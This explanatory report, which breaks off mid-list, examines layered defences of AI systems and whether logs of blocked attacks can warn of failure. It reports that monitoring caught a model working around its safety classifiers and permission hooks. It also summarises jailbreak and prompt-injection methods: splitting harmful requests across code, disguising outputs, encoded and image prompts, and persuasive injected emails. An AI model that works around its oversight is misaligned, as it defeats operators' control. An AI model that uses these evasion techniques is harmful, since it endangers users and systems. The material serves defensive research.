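# Which defensive layer stopped an attack, as a leading indicator of AI system risk

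## How AI systems are defended in layers, and what a record of blocks contains

A deployed AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent built on a large language model, usually has several defences, or layers, between a user's request and any resulting harm. One layer checks who is asking, another scans the request, and another scans the reply. Each can log an entry when it stops something. Security engineers call this layered approach defence in depth. No layer is reliable alone, and the operator (the company that runs the system) counts on the layers failing at different times.

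People ordinarily use such a log to find out what happened in a particular case. A more ambitious use is to look for early signs of failure. If attacks that the first layer used to stop now reach the last one, the system may be closer to failing, even though nothing bad has happened yet. Safety engineers in older industries study near misses, events stopped shortly before they did harm, for much the same reason.

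A jailbreak is an attack that uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards and make it produce content it should withhold. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. This text can be in the user's message or in a web page or document that the model reads.

### The layers, in the order an attempt meets them

Account checks happen before anyone types a prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology; organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme. When Anthropic launched the first versions in June 2026, it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos users. The same request can therefore pass through fewer layers if it comes from a verified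 account, so a log that omits account type mixes records from two different systems.

The next layer is the input classifier, a smaller AI model that scores the prompt for signs of misuse before the main model replies. It can miss a harmful request that is split into harmless-looking pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it.

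The next layer is the main model's own refusal. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and this training sets the default behaviour for everyone. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Security Modules* that it is poorly suited to operators with their own restrictions, because adding one takes further training. Refusals are also awkward to log, because they are often just text in the reply, which a program has to recognise as a refusal before it can count as a block.

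A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token (a word or part of a word). The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the whole of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs roughly 8 billion.

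The output classifier reads the reply, often in batches while the model is still writing, and can cut it off partway. Attackers got past Anthropic's earlier version by having the model disguise its answers, such as by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

Limits on tools and permissions matter for agents, which run commands and change files as well as write text. The operator can isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, or grant it only the permissions that the task needs. This layer stops actions, which may or may not originate with a user. Anthropic reports that monitoring of its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks.

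The last layer is review after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread over many requests. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts at the networking company Cisco routinely review what the detectors caught and missed, and how the findings are used to develop new detection rules. Review comes too late to stop the request being reviewed, so an attack found at this layer counts as a detection, not a block, but the findings change what the earlier layers stop in the future.

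(The order is approximate. The model's refusal, the probe and the output classifier all act while the model writes its reply.)

### How the layers connect

How an operator connects the layers determines what each layer can log. In a *gated cascade*, each later layer receives only what the earlier ones let through, so the first block is final. In a *routed cascade*, a later layer receives only what an earlier one flagged or found uncertain, and the later layer makes the decision. Layers in *parallel* all receive everything.

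Take two layers, A in front and B behind, and suppose that in the routed version A can only escalate. Three attacks arrive, and the log ends up with quite different contents:

| The attack is one that… | Gated cascade | Routed cascade | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| both A and B would catch | A's block; nothing from B | A's flag, then B's block | a flag from each |
| only A would catch | A's block | A's flag, then B's clearance; the attack gets through | A's flag |
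| only B would catch | B's block | nothing; the attack gets through | B's flag |

An attack that only B would recognise gets through a routed cascade and leaves no log entry, because A passes it and B never runs. A gated cascade stops that attack, but when A blocks an attempt, the record doesn't show whether B would have blocked it too. An operator can find out by running B on attempts that A has already blocked, only to record its verdict. This is known as shadow evaluation.

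Running layers in parallel gives the fullest log but costs the most. Cost is a large part of why operators route traffic instead, even though the log then doesn't show what the first layer missed. In one version of Anthropic's system, only about 10% of traffic went on to the more expensive classifier, and the system cost 5.4 times less than running a single exchange classifier on everything, though some of that saving came from newer models and better engineering.

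### One request and its log line

Suppose that a user asks a coding assistant for help with a test script, and that the finished script would break into a login page. The pipeline is gated and the numbers are invented. The account is in good standing. The input classifier gives the prompt 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, well under its threshold of 0.80, because the prompt looks like ordinary debugging. The model does not refuse and starts writing. The probe's score climbs to 0.71, just short of its own threshold. After 212 tokens the output classifier reaches 0.91 and stops the reply. A full record might look like this, with each score followed by its threshold:

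```
time=09:14:03   account=7f3a   request=c81e   settings=v14
account_check      pass
input_classifier   0.42 / 0.80   pass
model_refusal      no
probe              0.71 / 0.75   pass
output_classifier  0.91 / 0.80   BLOCK at token 212
tool_limits        not reached
review             pending
```

With a record this complete, an engineer can see that the probe nearly caught the attempt, and can tell from the settings number whether a threshold changed between this block and last month's.

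The entry "not reached" matters because without it, a layer that never ran looks like a layer that approved. Zhang and colleagues argue that a serving system must distinguish a check that finished, one that never ran, and one that failed because its evidence was missing. The record also has to belong to the right request, which is hard to ensure because a serving system processes many users' requests in one shared computation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the bookkeeping that ties evidence to its request, their test system released 878 responses to harmful prompts that the same policy otherwise refused.

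Records in actual use can contain much less detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page for developers, shows the response a customer receives when a classifier declines a request. It contains an identifier, the model's name, a stop reason ("refusal"), a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio", a sentence of explanation, and counts of the tokens read and written. No field gives the layer's position in the pipeline. The output token count hints at it, since zero means the block came before any reply and a positive count means it came partway through. But the category can be empty, and according to Anthropic's billing guide, a classifier's block and a refusal by the model itself carry the same stop reason. Anthropic's internal logs may well contain more than its customers receive.

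The same service has a feature that would distort counts even in a perfect log. Customers can choose to have declined requests sent automatically to a fallback model. For about an hour after a request is declined, further requests in that conversation can skip the original model and go straight to the fallback. An attacker who tries ten variations in one conversation may then leave one block from the original model's classifiers instead of ten.

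### Pipelines in production

Anthropic moved from a gated arrangement to a routed one within about a year. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, which put one classifier on the input and one on the output. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the Claude.ai chatbot, that version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

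The version that Cunningham and colleagues built for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts with a probe on every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, and the system combines the two raw scores (higher means more likely harmful):

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Blending the scores improves accuracy but makes it harder to record which layer stopped an attack. Suppose the system refuses anything above 1.5 (an invented figure), the probe gives 3.0 and the classifier gives 0.5. The final score is 1.65 + 0.225 = 1.875, so the system refuses. A log entry reading "blocked at stage two" would be true, even though the second-stage classifier on its own would have allowed the exchange. The design also makes the late-layer share, the fraction of all blocks that the last layer makes, uninformative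 for these two layers, because every refusal comes from the second stage and the share would always be 100%.

Anthropic tried the system in a shadow deployment on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the refusal rate was 0.05%, so about one escalation in 110 ended in a refusal. Separately, red-teamers (people a developer recruits to attack its system) made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. Red-teamers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier input-and-output design. The new rate is lower, but it is a loose estimate because it is based on a single finding.

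*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, studies a cascade in which a probe and a language model check prompts for cyberattack requests. The system allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and the language model decides the rest. With the language model handling about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. Exactly one layer decides each prompt, so a log could record unambiguously which layer it was. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini products, though that does not mean this particular cascade is in production.

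OpenAI also routes content between classifiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast filter picks out content on a sensitive topic such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute examines only that content. A flag from the fast filter shows only that the content is on a sensitive topic, so it shouldn't be counted as a sign of attack. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, is designed to detect jailbreak attempts from the start. Two companies could therefore both report "first-layer flags" and mean different things.

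### Three measures of a layer

Suppose 10,000 requests reach a classifier, and 100 of them are attacks. The classifier flags 80 of the attacks and 99 of the 9,900 harmless requests.

- **Recall** is the fraction of real attacks that the layer catches: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the fraction of harmless traffic that it wrongly flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the fraction of its flags that are real attacks: 80 out of 179, or about 45%.

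More than half of the classifier's 179 flags are mistakes, even though its false-positive rate is only 1%. Precision is the measure most directly relevant to a log of blocks, because the log contains those flags. The log omits the 20 attacks that the classifier missed, so nobody can calculate recall from the log alone.

### The proposal as six premises

The proposal draws on a comparison from accident research. In 1990 James Reason of the University of Manchester compared an organisation's defences to a row of Swiss cheese slices, whose holes are weak points that keep changing in size and position. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through. In this picture, a hazard that reaches the fifth slice is informative because holes in the first four had already lined up.

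The picture needs some adjustment for AI systems because attackers, unlike mechanical faults, look for the holes on purpose. The holes in different slices may also line up, since layers with similar training tend to miss similar things. A layer that misses the same attacks as an existing one adds little protection. Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap on jailbreak attempts. Two separate classifiers ranked the attempts more similarly than a probe and a classifier did, and pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers.

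With that in place, the case for reading the log as an early warning comes down to six premises:

1. A blocked attempt would otherwise have done harm.
2. The log names the layer that made the difference.
3. The fewer layers an attempt had left to pass, the closer it came to harm.
4. Enough of the blocks are real attacks for the counts to carry information.
5. A shift towards late layers reflects what attackers are doing, and not a change in ordinary traffic or in the system's settings.
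6. The shift comes before the harm, early enough for someone to act on it.

The argument depends on all six. Even a log that records every layer's verdict perfectly is useless as a warning if late catches only start to rise after the first successful attack. Late catches could also rise well before any successful attack for a harmless reason, such as a new group of customers asking innocent questions about chemistry.

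Developers' own accounts cast doubt on some of the premises. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and that it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Many blocks within the margin stopped requests that would have done no harm, which is evidence against premise 1 and, if there are enough such blocks, against premise 4.

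Premise 5 also looks shaky, at least for raw counts. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, and in testing the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A weekly chart of blocks could therefore show a sharp rise for cybersecurity in July and a sharp fall for biology in August, even if attackers had changed nothing. An operator could in principle correct for this because it knows when it changed its own settings, but outsiders reading a published total would find that harder.

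Anthropic publishes some totals. At Fable 5's launch, it said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, a figure that combines all the classifiers. The Sonnet 4.5 trial comes closer to a count by layer because it separates the probe's escalations from the final refusals. The two sets of figures are not comparable, because one counts sessions and the other counts individual queries, on different models with different safeguards. The trial's numbers are also totals for a single month and don't show how many refusals stopped real attacks. Testing premises 5 and 6 would require the same counts every month, along with the settings in force and a record of the attacks that got through.

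## When a blocked attempt counts as a near miss

The first premise is that a blocked attempt would otherwise have caused harm. Testing this premise requires a clear definition of a near miss, and safety engineers use more than one.

*Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) describes an accident as a sequence in which something goes wrong, the situation grows more dangerous step by step, and finally people get hurt or equipment breaks. A *precursor* is any such sequence that stops before the end. A *near miss* is a precursor that stops close to the end, with only a few of the accident's elements missing. Near misses are worth studying because they share many causes with accidents but do far less damage. Gnoni and Saleh accept that the line between a near miss and an ordinary precursor is partly subjective, and that an organisation may need to define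 it more precisely for its own purposes.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) defines a near miss as an incident that injured nobody and damaged nothing, but easily could have with a slight shift in time or position.

Gnoni and Saleh define a near miss by how far a sequence got, while OSHA defines it by how little would have had to change for harm to occur, so the two definitions can disagree. Suppose an input classifier with a threshold of 0.80 gives a request for malware a score of 0.81 and blocks it, and every later layer would have let the request through. For Gnoni and Saleh this is only a precursor, because the sequence had barely begun, but it is a near miss in OSHA's sense because a slightly different wording would have led to harm. Now suppose an output classifier cuts off a nearly finished set of weapon instructions that could never have worked. This is a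 near miss by Gnoni and Saleh's definition because the sequence was almost complete, but not by OSHA's, because no small change would have led to harm.

An early-warning metric needs both ideas. Together, they define a near miss as a sequence of events that would have ended in harm if something had not stopped it shortly before. Premise 1 covers only whether harm would have followed, and premise 3 covers how close the sequence came to it.

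### Block, hazard, near miss and incident

For an assistant that reads a user's email and can send messages, a *block* is a decision by one of the assistant's defensive layers to stop something, such as a classifier rejecting an incoming email. The decision counts as a block whether or not the email was dangerous.

A *hazard* is a condition or event that could lead to harm. A classifier outage is a hazard even if no attack arrives. Gnoni and Saleh call this kind of hidden weakness an accident pathogen. Their example is a nuclear plant whose emergency power has failed, a fault that has no effect until the main power fails too.

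A near miss needs an actual chain of events. For example, a planted email gets the assistant to send the user's bank details to a stranger, and a permission check stops the message on its way out. If the message leaves, the result is an *incident*, at least in the narrower sense of the word. (Some databases use "incident" for near misses as well.)

To tell which blocked attempts were near misses, someone has to work out what would have happened without the block. Block telemetry doesn't record that, and normally nobody can observe it, because the block ended the sequence.

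### A contest that let flagged attacks run

One large experiment did make the alternative outcome visible. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest, organised by Microsoft and several research institutes, in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions over two phases. The first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, accounts for 370,724 of them. The second tested new attacks against stronger defences.

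Each contestant wrote an email. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about a project, and the assistant passed the relevant emails to a language model. The contestant tried to make the model call its email tool and send the word "confirmation" to a particular address. At the hardest level, the contestant had to make it send a profit forecast from someone else's email. One successful entry read like a note from a harried colleague who promised pizza and beer in return for the confirmation.

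The first phase had 40 sub-levels, each combining a retrieval set-up, a model and a defence. The models were Microsoft's open model Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Three of the defences were detectors: a commercial text classifier from Microsoft, a language model instructed to judge each email, and TaskTracker, a probe that compares the model's activations before and after it reads the emails. A fourth, spotlighting, marks up the emails so that the model can distinguish them from the user's instructions, but does not detect attacks. Some sub-levels used all the defences at once.

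The detectors flagged emails but did not stop the assistant from processing them, so the organisers could record whether it called the email tool, to what address and with what content. A flag still disqualified the entry. In a deployed system, the flag would have ended the attempt, and nobody would have learned whether the assistant would have called the tool.

These are the rounded counts for the first phase, with each percentage taken from the top of its column:

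| What happened | Flagged by a detector | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The email reached the model | 183,000 | 180,000 |
| The model called the email tool | 34,000 (19%) | 7,200 (4%) |
| It also used the right address | 28,600 (16%) | 6,100 (3%) |
| It also sent the right content | 21,400 (12%) | 3,000 (2%) |

About 12% of the flags therefore stopped an attack that would have fully succeeded. The figure depends on what counts as harm. A contestant who got the address right and the content wrong failed, but a company might object to any email its assistant sends on a stranger's instructions. By that broader standard, the share is 19%.

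As a claim about every block, premise 1 is false here: roughly four flagged emails in five would not have made the assistant send anything. Still, the flags carried information. A flagged email was about seven times as likely to be a complete attack as an unflagged one. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off, in which wording that is forceful enough to move the model is also easier to detect. Of the 24,400 complete attacks, 88% drew a flag. (That isn't the detectors' recall, because the unflagged column includes the spotlighting sub-levels, which had no detector.)

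Even if most blocks are not near misses, a rise in blocks could still indicate a rise in near misses, provided a steady fraction of the blocked attacks would otherwise have done harm. But the fraction does not look steady. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on other models. The attacks triggered an unauthorised tool call 58% of the time with GPT-4o, 47% with GPT-5 mini and about 23% with GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. An operator who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 at that setting could see the same number of blocks each week while the number of near misses among them fell by more than half.

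New attacks show a similar spread. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model write 500 new prompts based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and only 10 against GPT-5.2. Whether a blocked email was a near miss depends partly on the model behind the filter, so an operator would have to measure the fraction again whenever the model changes.

### Why the contest's 12% is not a rate for deployed systems

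Contestants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked. They also got feedback on each step, so a contestant could learn that a flagged email had influenced the model, keep the part that worked and concentrate on disguising it. An attacker whose email is silently filtered out learns much less. Getting feedback may have helped contestants raise the share of flagged emails that were complete attacks.

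Other features of the contest probably lowered it. Failed attempts carried no penalty, so people could submit long runs of half-formed ones. Contestants also sent harmless text to see how the defences reacted. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model label the phase 1 prompts that never triggered the tool. It labelled about 104,600 as injections, 9,500 as not injections and 23,900 as unclear.

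The counts also reflect where teams chose to spend their time. A team could work on one sub-level for days and then try its best email on all the others. The 370,724 submissions in phase 1 contain only 169,598 different prompts. For this reason, Abdelnabi and colleagues consider the raw success rate a poor measure of difficulty and prefer the fraction of teams that eventually solved a sub-level.

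The largest difference is that an office inbox receives mostly ordinary mail rather than the attacks that a contest inbox receives. Each ordinary email that a detector flags counts as a block but not as a near miss, so a deployed detector could easily have a near-miss share far below 12%, even against equally skilled attackers.

An operator who wants a measured figure can use the contest's method by running a sample of blocked attempts through an isolated copy of the system, with its tools disconnected, and recording what the model tries to do. Unlike shadow evaluation of the later classifiers, this requires running the main model as well. That is fairly safe for an email assistant, but with a request about biological weapons it would mean generating the text that the block prevented, so few people should have access to the results.

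### Hard cases

When a defense wrongly blocks a harmless request, there is no accident sequence, so the block is neither a near miss nor a precursor. Such blocks need not be rare. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their detectors on 1,000 real work emails from Enron, which are full of ordinary instructions such as requests to forward a report. The language-model judge flagged 5% of the emails, and 10% were flagged by at least one detector.

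Suppose a script sends 10,000 copies of an old jailbreak to a chatbot, and the input classifier blocks them all. If the jailbreak no longer works on the model, these are not near misses. Even if it does work, the classifier stopped the attack at its first step, and the 10,000 copies are arguably one event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

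Ten thousand *different* attempts are a hazard even while every one fails, because persistence often works. Contest teams that beat the text classifier had first made 89 unsuccessful submissions on average, and those that beat the language-model judge had made 506. Each failed attempt may be trivial, but together they are a search for a gap in the defences.

**An attack that would have failed anyway** is not a near miss, however malicious the sender. Most flagged emails in the contest were of this kind: about 149,000 of the 183,000 never triggered the tool. You can't tell from a block alone whether the attack would have succeeded. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails on one run may succeed on the next. Rerunning each attack once gives a reasonable estimate of how many would have succeeded across thousands of blocks, but it isn't reliable for any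 single block.

A record of blocks omits attacks that failed by luck, because no layer stopped them. In the contest, 4,200 unflagged emails made the model call the email tool and failed only because the address or the content was wrong. If harm means reaching the contest's full goal, these are near misses on either definition, since the sequence had almost finished and a small correction would have completed it. Counted together with the 21,400 complete attacks that the detectors flagged, they make up about one in six near misses.

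Roughly 9,000 more emails never reached the model because the assistant's search did not select them. Some might have succeeded if the user had phrased the question differently. A real attack that fails because a server times out belongs in the same group. An operator can catch some of these cases by logging malformed tool calls, timeouts and retrieval failures alongside the blocks. Gnoni and Saleh describe a precedent in aviation, where routine checks of flight recorders find moments when an aircraft left its normal operating limits, whether or not the pilot filed a report.

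A model's refusal counts as a near miss only if it was fragile, meaning that a slight change would have led to harm. If the model complies with the same dangerous request on one run in 20, its refusals are fragile, because an attacker needs only about 20 tries on average to succeed. If it refuses on every one of 1,000 runs, a refusal is not a near miss.

An agent can also defeat an attack without refusing anything. In the contest, about 173,000 unflagged emails led to no tool call. When a model ignores a planted instruction and summarises the email as usual, there is no refusal to log, and an outside observer can't tell whether the model resisted the attack or the attack was too weak to work on any model.

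### Near misses in AI incident rules

An operator might hope to borrow a definition from the law. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main incident databases and statutes, and found that they disagree about whether an event without harm counts at all. None of them was written with routine blocks in mind, so the last column below is an interpretation:

| Scheme | Are near misses included? | Would a routine block qualify? |
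|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public collection | Yes, as "near harm" events | Only if harm was close |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public collection | Yes, if the event becomes public and amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | No |
| OECD definition of an AI incident | No | No |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | In one clause, on models that deceive their developer | No |
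| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, whose definition it adopts | No |

The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies once harm has happened, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists early detection of risks as one of the duty's aims, but a report filed after harm can only help protect people who have not yet been harmed.

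California's law comes closer to covering near misses. Most of its reporting categories also require harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a permission check stopped a model that was secretly trying to switch off its own monitoring, the developer might have to report the event within 15 days. The clause would not cover a blocked request from a user.

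The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a separate category, the "serious AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to serious harm. A blocked attack might qualify if it was real and its target was important enough. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, objects that "could plausibly" gives a company's staff no clear procedure for deciding what to report, especially if nobody on duty knows the sector under attack.

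Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reporting as of April 2026, although aviation, chemical safety and banking all have rules or standards that deal with near misses. Under the near-miss test in their proposal, a narrowly averted incident leads to an "alert" if it revealed a failure mode that affects other systems or countries. An alert calls for sharing information but not for an international response. They applied the test to an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, where security researchers had obtained about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. The incident led to an alert because the actual harm was low but the potential harm was severe.

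A routine block would not count as a near miss, since a filter that works as intended reveals no new weakness. A block by a later layer could count, for example when an attack gets through an input classifier that several companies use and only one company's output classifier stops it. The other companies would then have a reason to want to know about the attack.

Ortega's proposal depends less on how close any single attempt came to succeeding. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, which the company would have to report within 24 hours. Suppose the company claims that its input classifier stops 95% of attempts to get help with cyberattacks. One more block by that classifier would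 be consistent with the claim and need no report, but if the output classifier had to stop a third of the attempts in a month, that would contradict the claim even if no attack succeeded.

Ortega draws on US nuclear rules, under which a plant must report events that set off its reactor protection or emergency cooling systems, even if those systems work perfectly. That is probably the closest industrial counterpart to reporting a block. But emergency cooling rarely comes on, while Anthropic refused 0.05% of traffic in its trial on Sonnet 4.5, which would be 5,000 refusals a day on a service with 10 million daily exchanges. Requiring a report for each one would overwhelm the regulator. Ortega's test avoids this, but Ortega acknowledges that it would give companies an incentive to claim as little as possible, so a government body might need to review each case before release.

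The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that, as of August 2026, only about a quarter had relatively stable mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, and describe a dispute over whether to make reporting compulsory. Supporters want to see emerging risks early, but a broader duty to report would mean more work for companies and for the authorities that read the reports. For now, the evidence stays mostly with developers. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see the most at the hazard stage and have the least incentive to report it.

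## Which layer deserves the credit for a block

A typical log records the first layer that blocked an attempt, but another layer might have stopped the same attempt. The log therefore doesn't establish the second premise, that the attempt would have succeeded without the recorded layer.

Credit for a block can mean three things. The *first blocker* is the layer that stopped the attempt. A *capable* layer is one that would have stopped the attempt if it had reached that layer. A *necessary* layer is one whose absence would have let the attempt through. The premise is about necessary layers, but an ordinary log records first blockers.

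The three come apart even in a simple gated cascade. Suppose a system has an input classifier, an output classifier and a permission check, in that order, and four attacks arrive:

| Attack | First blocker | Capable layers | Necessary layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known jailbreak that asks for malware and tries to run it | Input classifier | All three | None |
| A plain request for a harmful answer written in code words | Input classifier | Input classifier | Input classifier |
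| A request for malware, hidden in a puzzle | Output classifier | Output classifier and permission check | None |
| Harmless-looking steps that end in a forbidden file transfer | Permission check | Permission check | Permission check |

The input classifier is credited in the log with two blocks, but it was necessary for only one. No single layer was necessary to stop the well-known jailbreak, since any one of the three would stop it alone. The layers are still useful, because the jailbreak would get through if an operator removed all three.

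The last layer of a gated cascade is both the first blocker and the necessary layer for anything it blocks. If the permission check blocks something, every earlier layer has already passed it and no later layer remains. This helps the early-warning proposal, which focuses mostly on late blocks. It is less clear which layer deserves credit for early blocks, which make up the rest of the total, or for blocks in systems that are not simple gated cascades.

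### What the first block hides

Web firewall operators met this problem before AI developers did. Core Rule Set's *Self-Contained Mode*, a documentation page for a widely used set of firewall rules, describes an older setting in which the first matching rule ends the request. That setting is faster, but the log contains only the first threat detected. The current default runs all the rules, adds up their scores and then decides whether to block the request. This takes more processing but produces a more accurate log.

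Most chatbot filters still stop checking a prompt after the first block. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied pipelines with a guardrail, a filter that reads each prompt before the main model does. When the guardrail blocks a prompt, the model never receives it and a fixed refusal message replaces the reply, so the researchers could count the guardrail's blocks and the model's refusals separately.

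Each test used 100 encoded harmful requests. When the guardrail checked the prompts in encoded form, as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30, and the model refused 34 to 44 of the rest. The researchers then gave the guardrail the plain request behind each encoding, which no real defender could do. It blocked 98, so only two prompts reached the model. The model refused about one of them, though it was no less cautious than before.

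The same study shows that a first blocker's count can far exceed the harm it prevented. In another test, the harmful requests were pictures of text. A guardrail that can read images blocked 99 of 100 before they reached the model Qwen3-VL-8B. Without any guardrail, that model gave harmful answers to only 6 of the 100, so at most about 6 of the 99 blocks prevented a harmful answer. In front of Pixtral 12B, a more compliant model, the same guardrail cut harmful answers from 60% to 2%. Someone reading only a log of the guardrail's blocks could not tell these two cases apart.

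A late layer can look weak for the same reason. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a detector that sets traps for a hijacked agent, such as fake credentials that no legitimate task would use. The detector raised an alarm on only 26% to 37% of attack attempts, mostly because the model had already refused the others and there was nothing to detect. On commercial models, it caught 91% to 100% of the attacks that the agent obeyed.

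Email security companies are arguing publicly about which layer deserves the credit for a block. Microsoft (2026) compared its Defender filter alone with Defender behind another company's gateway and Defender followed by another company's filter. Over four quarters, it found that the filters placed after Defender raised the catch of malicious email by an average of 0.29%. Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox* replies that the benchmark did not count threats that its product stops before delivery. Both companies sell email security, and both could be right. Check Point's product may stop a great deal of malicious email, nearly all of which Defender would have stopped anyway. To find out, someone would have to run both filters on the same messages.

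### Replaying an attack without its first blocker

One way to find the capable and necessary layers is to switch off the layer that first blocked the attack and run the attack again. *JANUS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on web applications that exploit unsafe deserialization, where a program rebuilds data objects sent by a stranger and can end up running the stranger's commands. The defences are rules at a gateway, rules inside the application, and limits on what the application may do to the machine it runs on.

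When a rule blocks an attack, JANUS restores a copy of the system to its earlier state, disables that rule and sends the attack again. It repeats this until the attack succeeds or no remaining rule blocks it. If only one rule blocks an attack, that rule is a single point of failure. A rule is a candidate for removal if other rules also block every attack it blocks. However, two candidates may be each other's only backup, in which case removing both would open a gap.

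In a test on Jenkins, a server that software teams use to build and test code, the finished defence stopped all four attacks that the researchers had held back for the test. Replays showed that the gateway alone would have stopped one, the machine limits two, and the application filter all four. Crediting each block to the first layer that stopped the attack would have given the gateway one, the filter three and the machine limits none. The filter must have been necessary for at least one attack, since the other two layers could stop at most three between them.

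The replays are practical in this setting. A typical run of JANUS used 680 replays, 110 of them for attribution, and 94% of the resulting entries were conclusive. When Yang and colleagues built defences without this attribution, the share of held-out attacks that succeeded rose from 6.2% to 10.9%. Attacks on language models are harder to replay because a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time.

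### BARBICAN: 7,441 blocks and 152 outcomes

Switching a layer off is more complicated in a routed cascade, because the layer is part of the routing and also produces a verdict on each input. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined this in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* using BARBICAN, a gateway their research group built to screen what passes between an AI model and its external tools.

The design has four tiers. Fixed text patterns catch obvious attacks, and a semantic tier then scores each input by how closely its meaning resembles known types of attack. A calibration tier sets two thresholds for that score. Inputs between the thresholds go to the arbitrator, a small neural classifier. The gateway is *fail-closed*, meaning it blocks anything still unresolved at the end.

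The benchmark contained 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The gateway sent 7,453 to the arbitrator, and 96.82% of those were attacks. This is what happened to them:

| Arbitrator's verdict | What the gateway did | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, with confidence | Blocked | 4,611 |
| Malicious, without confidence | Blocked by default | 1,500 |
| Benign | Blocked by default | 1,330 |
| Benign | Released | 12 |

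A log that credits each block to the stage where it happened would give the arbitration stage 7,441 blocks. In 1,330 of those cases, the arbitrator had judged the input harmless and the default rule blocked it anyway. (The default was usually right, as 99% of the inputs that the arbitrator called benign were attacks.)

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested how much the arbitrator's verdicts mattered by using *constant substitution*, which keeps the arbitrator running and the routing unchanged but overwrites every verdict with a fixed answer. When that answer was "malicious", the gateway also blocked the 12 inputs it had originally released. When it was "benign", the gateway released 140 inputs it had originally blocked. The verdict could therefore change the outcome for 152 inputs, all of them attacks. It was necessary for 140 of the 7,441 blocks, or just under 2%. The gateway would have blocked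 the other 7,301 whatever the arbitrator decided.

Researchers more often use *deletion*, in which they switch a stage off and count what changes. Deletion gave three different answers here, because someone has to decide what happens to the inputs that the missing stage would have handled:

- **12 decisions change** if the gateway uses its own fallback for an unavailable arbitrator, which treats every routed input as malicious.
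- **135 change** if the inputs stay unresolved with no verdict at all. A release rule lets some of them through, and the default blocks the rest.
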